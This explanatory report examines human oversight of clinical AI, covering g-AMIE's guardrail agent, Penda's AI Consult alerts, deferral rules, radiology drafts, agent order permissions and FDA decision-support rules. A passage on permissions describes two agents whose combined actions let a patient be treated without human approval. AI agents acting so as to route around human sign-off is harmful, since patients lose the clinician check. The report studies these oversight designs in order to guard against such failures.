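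If the fall is real and AI caused it, it is large and happened within about three months. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Anything else that changed at the centres that winter, such as the workload or the reasons for referral, could have contributed. The published confidence interval also matches one that treats every colonoscopy as independent, although only 19 endoscopists performed them all, so the true uncertainty may be greater. The endoscopists may also have kept their skills but paid less attention when they knew the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection without it.

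Other evidence on colonoscopy is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. Endoscopists may learn from AI marks in some settings and come to depend on them in others. Neither result alone shows whether patients are better or worse off overall, since a centre that always uses AI might find more adenomas even if its doctors would find fewer without it. A decline in unaided skill would still weaken the argument for giving the doctor the last word, because the doctor would be less able to recognise what the software had missed.

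To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning clinicians to start and stop using a tool at different times, with some using it throughout and others never using it. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started would directly measure the loss or gain in skill. This would be difficult in practice, because a hospital would have to take the tool away from doctors who are treating patients and have come to rely on it.

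## How do developers build the separation into systems that converse, draft and act?

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers gave clinicians a finished output and measured what they did with it. Developers can also change when the output arrives, who sees it first and what the software can do before a person agrees. These choices matter more with language models, because one model can interview a patient, write the diagnosis and fill in the prescription. Developers have to build any separation between these steps into the system around the model.

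### Taking the history without giving advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental language-model system for conversations with patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version that takes a patient's history but may not give "individualized medical advice". They define such advice as a diagnosis specific to the patient, or a recommendation of a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change suited to the patient's needs. For example, g-AMIE may ask whether a chest pain gets worse on the stairs but may not say that the pain sounds like angina.

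Three agents, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, divide the work:

1. The *dialogue agent* interviews the patient. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks further questions to distinguish between them, without disclosing the list. It then summarises the patient's answers and asks for corrections.
2. The *guardrail agent* checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it rewrites the reply, with a limit of three attempts.
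3. The *note agent* turns the conversation into a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message that explains both to the patient.

A physician later reviews the transcript, note and draft message on one screen. They can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Since the patient is no longer online, one physician can review cases whenever there is time.

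Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in 60 text-chat scenarios with actors playing patients. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories and were also barred from giving advice. Another 20 physicians, who had more experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had taken the history. Independent physicians rated most of the results, and an AI model scored the accuracy of the diagnoses.

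| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

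The study design favored g-AMIE. Physicians normally form and discuss a diagnosis while they take the history, and these clinicians had no training in withholding a diagnosis or consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The first row also shows how hard the ban is to define. Raters found possible advice in 6 of g-AMIE's 60 consultations, but considered none of it definite. In one case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement on which ones contained individual advice was 80 per cent, and a guardrail agent can't be expected to identify advice more consistently than people do.

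Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 per cent of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. This is a useful saving, though the two times come from separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

The benefit of the review is less clear. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the reviewers had improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some of this may reflect different ideas of a good note. Reviewers often shortened the note by cutting g-AMIE's explanation of its diagnosis, which a rater may have wanted to keep. Reviewers also corrected g-AMIE's factual errors, which is a good reason to have them. Still, the study gives little evidence that a physician's review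 improves the diagnosis itself.

The design hides the software's conclusion from the patient but shows it to the physician, who opens the case to find a diagnosis, a plan and a message ready to send. This could lead the physician, who has the authority to decide, to anchor on the software's conclusion, an effect researchers have found in other experiments. A stricter version could show only the transcript until the physician had entered a diagnosis, but physicians would then save less time.

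Another AMIE study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), drew the boundary differently. In it, 100 real patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE presented possible diagnoses to them as topics to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched each chat live, could stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. The treating clinician received the transcript and the list of diagnoses. The researchers withheld AMIE's treatment plan and used it only for comparison.

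In this design, patients hear the predictions early, and the clinician still chooses the treatment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, but judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The physicians watching the 100 chats never had to stop one, but with so few chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could be as high as about 3 in 100. The study had no control group. A clinic that assigned a physician to watch every chat would also save little physician time.

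### Checking the clinician's record

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its software, AI Consult, lets the clinician work first and then checks what they have written. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes how it works.

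When the clinician moves on from a field such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the record system sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

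In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. AI Consult displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because the heart rate already in his record was high. Through the stethoscope she heard a sign of a congenital heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The software had drawn her attention to the heart rate, and she found the defect herself. One success doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates what Penda wanted the software to do.

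Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. An early version ran only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda later tried running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

AI Consult has no numerical threshold like the stroke program's 0.60. Its alert colours depend on instructions and examples in the prompt, such as one that makes missing vital signs a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but this happened so often that Penda chose a more lenient standard. The value judgement behind each alert is therefore written in ordinary language. A doctor can read and dispute it, but can't calculate the ratio of harm to benefit it implies.

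Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without AI Consult contained one. But the reviewers worked from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

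In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

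WEMU reports this result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. But the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI, so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The trial found better written diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, and no sign that the software harmed anyone.

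An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from Penda and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians, who were free to disagree, followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was justified in only 284 cases. They often set aside advice that the panel thought was sound, whereas radiologists in the mammography experiments tended to accept wrong suggestions.

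Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians in the 2025 study initially did not act on more than 35 per cent of critical warnings. Following the alerts might have prevented two patients' deaths. Penda could make red alerts harder to override, but forcing clinicians to comply would also have made them follow the 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice. Requiring a call to a senior colleague before overriding a red alert would be a reasonable compromise, at least in clinics where one is available.

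### Leaving some cases to a person

AI Consult checks every visit in the same way, whereas a system that defers needs a rule for choosing which cases to pass to a person. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is an early example. It learns from past cases for which the hospital has the AI's score, a clinician's opinion and the correct answer. From these it works out the scores at which the clinician has been more reliable than the AI.

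A simple version of such a rule compares expected harm. For cases with an AI score of s, let H_AI(s) be the average harm from the AI's errors and H_doc(s) the average harm from the doctor's errors. Let c be the cost of having the doctor read the case, in the same units. The system should defer when:

H_AI(s) − H_doc(s) > c

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old chest X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and both the AI and a doctor have read all of them.

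| AI score for disease | X-rays | AI errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 300 | 90 | 45 |
| Above 0.7 | 200 | 12 | 16 |

In the first calculation, every error counts as one unit of harm and the doctor's time as 0.05 units per X-ray. In the middle group, the AI's average harm is 90/300 = 0.30 and the doctor's is 45/300 = 0.15. The difference of 0.15 is more than the 0.05 for the doctor's time, so the system defers to the doctor. In the other two groups, the AI makes fewer errors than the doctor, so it keeps the cases. Together, the AI and the doctor make 10 + 45 + 12 = 67 errors, compared with 112 for the AI alone and 81 for the doctor alone, and the doctor reads only 300 X-rays.

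Suppose that a missed disease does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The AI clears every X-ray below 0.2, so its 10 errors there are all missed diseases, and the average harm is 10 × 9/500 = 0.18. If 4 of the doctor's 20 errors are missed diseases and 16 are false alarms, the doctor's average harm is (4 × 9 + 16)/500 = 0.104. The difference is now 0.076, so the doctor should read these 500 X-rays, which the AI handled alone under the first rule. The rule for who decides therefore depends on a value judgement, as an alert threshold does.

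The doctor's error rates in the table also come from readings made without the software, and clinicians who know that a system has deferred may perform worse. The rates are averages, so the rule may send a case to a doctor who is worse than the AI at that kind of X-ray. The hospital can estimate the rates only if it has confirmed answers for many similar cases, and these are much harder to get for open-ended conversations than for X-rays.

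Newer conversational systems use simpler rules. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. It sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, excludes high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. These rules are easy to explain, but neither involves estimating whether a person would do better than the software. ASHABot's rule also depends on the software detecting when it can't answer correctly, and language models can give wrong answers fluently. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, reports that an FDA discussion paper on generative AI lists abilities that manufacturers might have to demonstrate, including recognising when to refuse to answer.

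### Signing a machine's draft

In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, and in June Aidoc announced that its product First Read had received it too. Both products use generative AI to draft a preliminary report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to review. As Mondaq explains, the designation is meant to help with the development and review of promising devices. It doesn't mean the FDA has cleared or approved either product for sale, and it isn't evidence of how carefully radiologists will check the drafts.

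Older detection software marks suspicious places on an image and leaves the report to the radiologist. Newer software drafts the report itself, covering the whole image, including abnormalities that are absent. To write "no collapsed lung", a radiologist normally has to look for one. If the draft already contains that sentence, the radiologist can leave it in without looking, and the finished report will read the same.

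Senior doctors routinely sign reports that trainees have drafted, and a senior radiologist who examines the image and agrees with the trainee has surely made a diagnosis. The same could be said of a radiologist who checks a report drafted by software. However, the senior radiologist usually knows what a particular trainee tends to miss, and can ask how the trainee reached a conclusion. A radiologist using a new drafting product has to learn its weaknesses from experience, and its mistakes may be written as fluently as the rest of the report.

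When a radiologist signs the report, the signature gives it authority whether or not the radiologist has made a diagnosis. The radiologist has made one only if they examined the image closely enough that they would probably have refused to sign a wrong draft.

Counting edits is a poor way to tell whether a clinician has checked a draft. The physicians who reviewed cases from g-AMIE and two comparison groups thought that about 40 per cent of sections needed a clinically relevant edit, yet their edits did little to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. A radiologist who changes nothing may still have checked every line. Reading time is more informative. Suppose a radiologist used to spend two minutes examining an X-ray and one minute dictating the report. A draft can save most of the dictation time, but if the total falls to 40 seconds, the radiologist must also be spending less time on the image.

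A draft can also leave more of the decision to the person who signs it. Wang and colleagues tested a lung cancer system that produces plans with conditions for changing them. For a 68-year-old with a suspected recurrence who already needed continuous oxygen, the system ranked conservative radiotherapy first, but made it depend on unresolved questions, such as whether tests would confirm the recurrence and whether the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. The plan was to go ahead with local treatment if the answers were favourable, switch to palliative or supportive care if they were unfavourable, and keep to the more cautious option and set a reassessment if they remained uncertain.

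A physician who adopts this plan still has to answer the questions. With the system's help, physicians improved most at setting out alternative treatments and the conditions for each. The study was an offline exercise, so it can't show whether patients would have received better treatment. Developers of a radiology product could do something similar by leaving the main finding blank for the radiologist to fill in, though this would make the draft less attractive to a busy department.

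### Permission to act

Software that can place orders is in one respect easier to control than software that talks. An order is a structured entry in a hospital's computer system, so the hospital can block it with ordinary access controls, whatever the model writes. Deciding whether a sentence counts as advice requires interpreting it, which is why g-AMIE uses one language model to check another's replies. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) note in *Redrawing the AI Map* that organisations already build authority into their information systems through permissions, approval steps and audit logs.

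Suppose a stroke unit uses an AI agent to prepare follow-up scans and changes to blood pressure drugs. The hospital could enforce the separation as follows:

- The agent has its own account, which can read the records of patients on the unit and no others.
- It can write draft orders to a holding area that the pharmacy and the scanning department never act on.
- Only a clinician's login can release an order. The approval covers one patient and one exact order, so if the agent later changes the dose, it needs a new approval.
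- A log stores the data the agent used, its draft, any changes, and the name of the person who approved the order and when.

In this arrangement, the agent can't give a drug on its own, even if the model makes a mistake or misreads its instructions. Requiring a signature for each order, with no "approve all" button, makes the approval explicit and specific to the case. Liu and Liu also require the approval to be informed, which is harder to ensure. The log can record that the specialist opened the patient's kidney results before signing, but not whether the specialist thought about them.

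The hospital may also want to let the agent release some orders, such as one for a routine scan the day after treatment, without individual approval. It would set the conditions in the "automation scope of practice" that Liu and Liu propose, a term adapted from the rules on what a health professional may do. If those conditions are not met, the system can withhold an action, move the agent to a lower level of authority or suspend its actions.

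In the stroke unit, the scope might allow the agent to order the routine scan for adults whose recovery is going as expected. If a patient gets worse, the agent withholds the routine order and alerts the specialist. If laboratory results stop arriving, the hospital's system restricts the agent to drafting orders for approval. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the system suspends the agent until the hospital has tested the new one. This last condition matters because, according to Mondaq, the FDA is concerned that manufacturers may not fully control the outside models their products depend on.

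Automatic downgrading removes the system's authority even if nobody on the ward has noticed the problem. But it works only for failures that someone anticipated and the system can detect. A gradual change in the kinds of patients on the unit is harder to detect than a late laboratory result.

Permissions can also fail when systems work together. One agent may be allowed only to draft orders, while another company's software automatically approves any order it classifies as routine. Both stay within their permissions, but the patient can be treated without a person's approval. Liu and Liu include interacting systems among the problems that controls have to address, so a hospital needs to check the whole path from draft to action as well as the permissions on each product's account.

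Some of the most important rules may be in an agent's instructions rather than its permissions. Suppose a hospital allows an agent to draft replies to patients, and a staff member adds an instruction to treat messages about chest pain as urgent. That instruction now affects who gets help first. Hydari and Muzaffar use "rule debt" to mean the burden that builds up when such rules move into agents' instructions without an owner, a version history or tests. Penda's definitions of red and yellow alerts are also in a prompt, but its clinical team tested and revised them. The risk is greater in a hospital where many departments write their own instructions and nobody keeps a list. Hydari and Muzaffar offer rule debt as a theory and haven't measured how often it happens.

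The automation scope of practice is also untested. Liu and Liu apply their scheme to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and say that these examples don't establish that delegated actions are safe. They want independent researchers to study whether the scheme is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care. Such studies should pay particular attention to downgrading, because it sends work back to clinicians when their job is already harder. If the laboratory link fails at night, the doctor on duty has to approve every order that the agent normally places alone, while also caring for patients without their latest results.

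## Where does United States device law put the line?

A hospital can choose how much power to give an AI agent, but the manufacturer first has to know whether American law treats the agent as a medical device. The FDA can require evidence that a device is safe and effective before anyone sells it. It doesn't review products that aren't devices, so hospitals have to find out for themselves whether those products work.

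The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device broadly enough to cover software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, Congress removed five categories of software function from that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. One of them is clinical decision support, which section 520(o)(1)(E) of the amended Act defines by four criteria. The definition of a device applies to each function of a product separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

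The FDA has issued guidance on how it interprets the criteria and has revised that guidance several times. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January. It replaced a version issued on 6 January that contained a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may take a different approach if that approach satisfies the statute.

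### The four criteria

A software function falls outside the definition of a device only if its manufacturer intends it to meet all of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
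3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they make a decision about a patient.

Criterion 1 rules out certain inputs, including medical images and patterns. Under the FDA's reading, any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose counts as a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, so readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, while a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information.

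The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and its examples show how hard it is to divide. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition of a device. But software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's results for troponin, a marker of heart damage, is a device, partly because the FDA regards those results as a pattern.

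Criterion 2 covers information that clinicians normally exchange about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and a radiologist's written report. In January the FDA added that information can qualify even if clinicians don't commonly discuss it, as long as accepted sources support its relevance to care. A genetic variant that nobody has linked to the disease in question would not qualify.

Criterion 3 separates recommendations from directives. The FDA accepts software that gives a clinician a list of treatments, even a ranked one, because the clinician still has to choose. It does not accept a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which it regards as directing the clinician's judgement. The recipient must be a health professional, such as a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or technologist, and not a patient or carer.

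For criterion 4, the FDA recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and on what data. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. The FDA will accept other methods, but it does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check.

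Two of the FDA's examples show that whether software is a device can depend on the information it gives the clinician. In each, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments for a patient's diagnosis, and the two programs could run on the same code. The program for cancer drugs, which gives the oncologist the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, is not a device. The program for depression is a device because it does neither.

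### Pairs that differ in one feature

In January the FDA also published paired examples in which a small change to a function brings it under the agency's oversight. At a public meeting in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff explained which criterion each changed version fails.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | The FDA keeps the function under its oversight | Criterion the second version fails |
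|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Also analyses the image | 1 |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
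| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a care pathway | Assigns a patient with acute back pain from an injury to a care pathway | 4 |

The two cardiovascular programs can use the same inputs and give the same kind of number. A doctor who gets a long-term risk can check the blood pressure and smoking history behind it and discuss it with the patient next week. The FDA assumes that a doctor warned of a possible heart attack within the next day will act before reviewing the basis for the warning, and may never review it.

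In the radiology examples, software may work from a radiologist's description of the image in words without being a device, and may even name a diagnosis for the radiologist to confirm. But if the software makes even one measurement on the image itself, the function is a device. The FDA also accepts as medical information a summary of what legally marketed detection software found, such as the number of places it marked, so a program outside the FDA's oversight can use the output of a regulated device.

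### What changed from 2022

Some of the functions in the table's first column would have been subject to device regulation under the previous guidance, from 2022, because they give the clinician one answer instead of several and so fail criterion 3. In January the FDA announced enforcement discretion for such functions, meaning it does not intend to enforce requirements that may legally apply. This applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other three criteria.

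The change solves a problem with the old reading, which might have required a manufacturer whose software had found one sensible treatment to add inferior ones to make a list. The extra options would not have helped doctors.

However, the FDA doesn't say who decides that only one option is appropriate, and in practice the software often will. One of its examples is a program that normally lists several possible diagnoses but gives only one when the others are "highly improbable". The program's estimate then determines whether the doctor sees any alternatives, and a doctor who doesn't see them is less likely to notice if the estimate is wrong.

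Some of the FDA's examples also fit the condition badly. Several antibiotics are suitable for many infections, and a patient with chronic back pain may reasonably prefer either an operation or more physiotherapy. The appropriate choice can depend on how the patient weighs benefit against harm, as the treatment threshold shows. When it does, software that doesn't know the patient's preferences can't establish that only one option is appropriate. The FDA's example of a treatment plan for cognitive impairment includes patient preferences among the inputs, but the antibiotic and back pain examples don't.

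The second change is that the FDA now considers urgency only under criterion 4. In 2022 it treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason to fail criterion 3. The change will affect the status of few products, because software for urgent decisions still fails. But it does limit the new discretion, which excuses a function that fails criterion 3 by giving a single answer. If that function also supports urgent decisions, it now clearly fails criterion 4 too, so the discretion does not cover it.

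The new position also makes more sense. An urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but urgency affects whether anyone has time to check it.

### A modest role does not exempt image software

Because criterion 1 depends on a program's inputs, the law can regulate a program with little influence on decisions more strictly than one with a lot. Software that analyses the intervals between a few heartbeats on a portable monitor, and recommends follow-up testing if they look irregular, is a device. Stroke triage software is also a device, even if it only notifies a specialist, because it analyses a scan. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs need not be a device, although a bad ranking could do far more harm than an unnecessary heart test.

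This rule has a reasonable defence. An oncologist can read the studies behind a ranking and judge whether the patient resembles the people in them, but nobody can check in the same way how a neural network weighed the pixels of a scan. The argument is strongest for data that people can't interpret unaided, such as spectroscopy readings, and weaker for X-rays, since a radiologist who doubts the software can look at the image. The rule probably has more to do with history than with this argument, since the FDA had regulated image and signal software as devices for many years and Congress left that arrangement in place.

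A program that lists asthma treatments can fall outside the device definition if it is written for doctors, but not if it is written for patients, because criterion 3 requires that the software be intended for health care professionals. The FDA gives the example of an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, which is a device. Under other policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some lower-risk functions, including some that patients use, so it does not review every health app.

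An urgent function is a device even if it works only from text. In the stroke case, a program could use the radiologist's report, without opening the scan, to indicate whether to give the clot-dissolving drug. The FDA lists almost exactly this function as a device. It also lists software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect sepsis and alerts a clinician, which closely fits Epic's sepsis alert. The list is in guidance, which only states the agency's current thinking, so a function's appearance there doesn't mean that the FDA has acted against any such product.

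Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring an excluded function back under device law by order. The Secretary must find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and must give notice and invite comments before issuing the order.

Congress wrote the four criteria for programs that make recommendations, and they barely address software that acts. An agent that releases a drug order by itself gives the clinician no recommendation to review, so it would presumably fail criteria 3 and 4. But the criteria don't distinguish this agent from a program that only gives one firm answer, even though the agent has much more power over what happens to the patient.

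### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, does make that distinction. It covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

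The paper's central idea is a grid for judging the risk of a software function. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain authorisation, explains the grid using the FDA's examples. One axis describes what the function does, in four steps:

- It gives non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
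- It gives information that directs an action, such as firm advice to seek emergency care.
- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes an action autonomously.

The other axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that only provides information can fall near the low end, as with advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash, or near the high end, as with advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department. Among autonomous actions, prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed streptococcal infection carries less risk than starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke.

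The activity axis resembles Liu and Liu's levels from A0 to A4, but it also depends on how strongly advice pushes the user towards an action. The FDA treats this directiveness as a continuum and would judge it by substance. Two chatbots with no power to act could therefore fall at different points on the axis if one gives more directive advice.

The FDA is considering testing products that talk to patients on realistic conversations instead of single answers, because a conversation may begin with general facts about headaches and end with advice to stop a medicine. It also recognises that patients may be unable to spot a wrong output, which could make the consequences more serious. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as a failure, because unnecessary visits do harm.

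According to Innolitics, the FDA holds that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is still considering this. The stricter view seems right, because a standard sentence at the end will do little to calm a frightened patient who reads "this could be a heart attack".

Judging how directive a system is from the substance of its output is harder than checking its permissions. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether AMIE had given individual advice at all, and FDA reviewers would have to make finer distinctions than that, so two manufacturers with similar products could receive different answers.

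### How the FDA might test such devices

A function's position on the grid would help determine how much evidence the manufacturer needs. A device that accepts any question cannot be tested on every possible question, just as doctors are not tested on every possible patient. The FDA is therefore considering a two-stage evaluation modeled on how doctors qualify. Both stages would apply to the finished device rather than the language model inside it.

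The first stage is benchmarking, in which the manufacturer runs the device through many standard cases without real patients. The FDA suggests ten areas to test. One is whether the device recognises uncertainty and defers to a clinician, and another is whether an agent stops for a human check before an irreversible action. The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics lists five methods in order of rigour:

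1. The manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. The device runs alongside real care, but clinicians don't see its outputs.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases.
5. Researchers study the device prospectively, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a trial. Shadow deployment, the second method, can show how accurate a device is on the hospital's own patients, but not what happens when a doctor sees the output, so a product that depends on a doctor's supervision needs some test that includes the doctor.

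The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to companies that would save money under this approach, strongly favours it because a study before sale covers one version of the model on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch later failures. But monitoring finds a failure only after the device has been used on patients, so the approach is easier to justify for advice on rashes than for stroke treatment.

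Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA will go through with this exchange. The agency has offered similar exchanges in earlier guidance but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thinks the FDA has skipped the more basic question of how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Without a specification, nobody can set a pass mark for the tests.

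The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say which generative functions are devices, what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, which run from low to high risk. A manufacturer can therefore place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs the FDA's permission to sell it.

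Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the FDA's discussion paper mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote, although how independently software directs or takes action is central to both that paper and the January guidance.

### One risk score under two labels

The missing connection matters for the cardiovascular risk score. In its January document, the FDA listed the score among functions that give only one clinically appropriate recommendation, but in its August document it used the score as an example of non-directive information. The August label is more accurate, because a 12 per cent risk of a heart attack is a prediction, not a recommendation.

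The labels can be partly reconciled, because the FDA used them for different purposes. In January it was explaining when device law applies. Under criterion 3 it objects to any specific "output or directive", so a function can fail the criterion by giving a specific output without directing anyone. In August it was ranking devices by risk, and a specific number can still be the least directive kind of output.

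The practical results are also compatible. The FDA leaves the long-term score alone in January and puts it on the lowest step of the activity axis in August. The 24-hour score fails criterion 4 in January. On the August grid it would presumably still be non-directive, but it would rank higher for severity of consequences, because a doctor who trusts a falsely low score may send home a patient who is about to have a heart attack.

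The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because enforcement discretion depends on there being only one appropriate recommendation, and that condition makes no sense for a score. A patient has one estimated risk however many treatments would be suitable. If the FDA regards a score as information, it could treat the long-term score as "supporting" a clinician's decision under criterion 3, and the score would then need no enforcement discretion. Manufacturers would prefer that, because a score under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and the FDA can withdraw the discretion whenever it revises the guidance.

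Neither label shows how much influence a score has once a clinic uses it. Suppose a clinic's policy is to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to everyone whose risk score exceeds 10 per cent. If the doctors follow the policy without considering each patient, the score in effect selects the treatment. The manufacturer sold only the score, and the clinic added the directive to treat. The FDA regulates the manufacturer's product, so it has little control over how the clinic uses the score, even if it has classified the score correctly.

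### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as "a meaningful conceptual advance". The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, wants the FDA to refine the grid and use it to set expectations about evidence. It also asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition. Otherwise, a grid that begins with plain information could seem to cover clinical decision support programs that Congress removed from the FDA's control.

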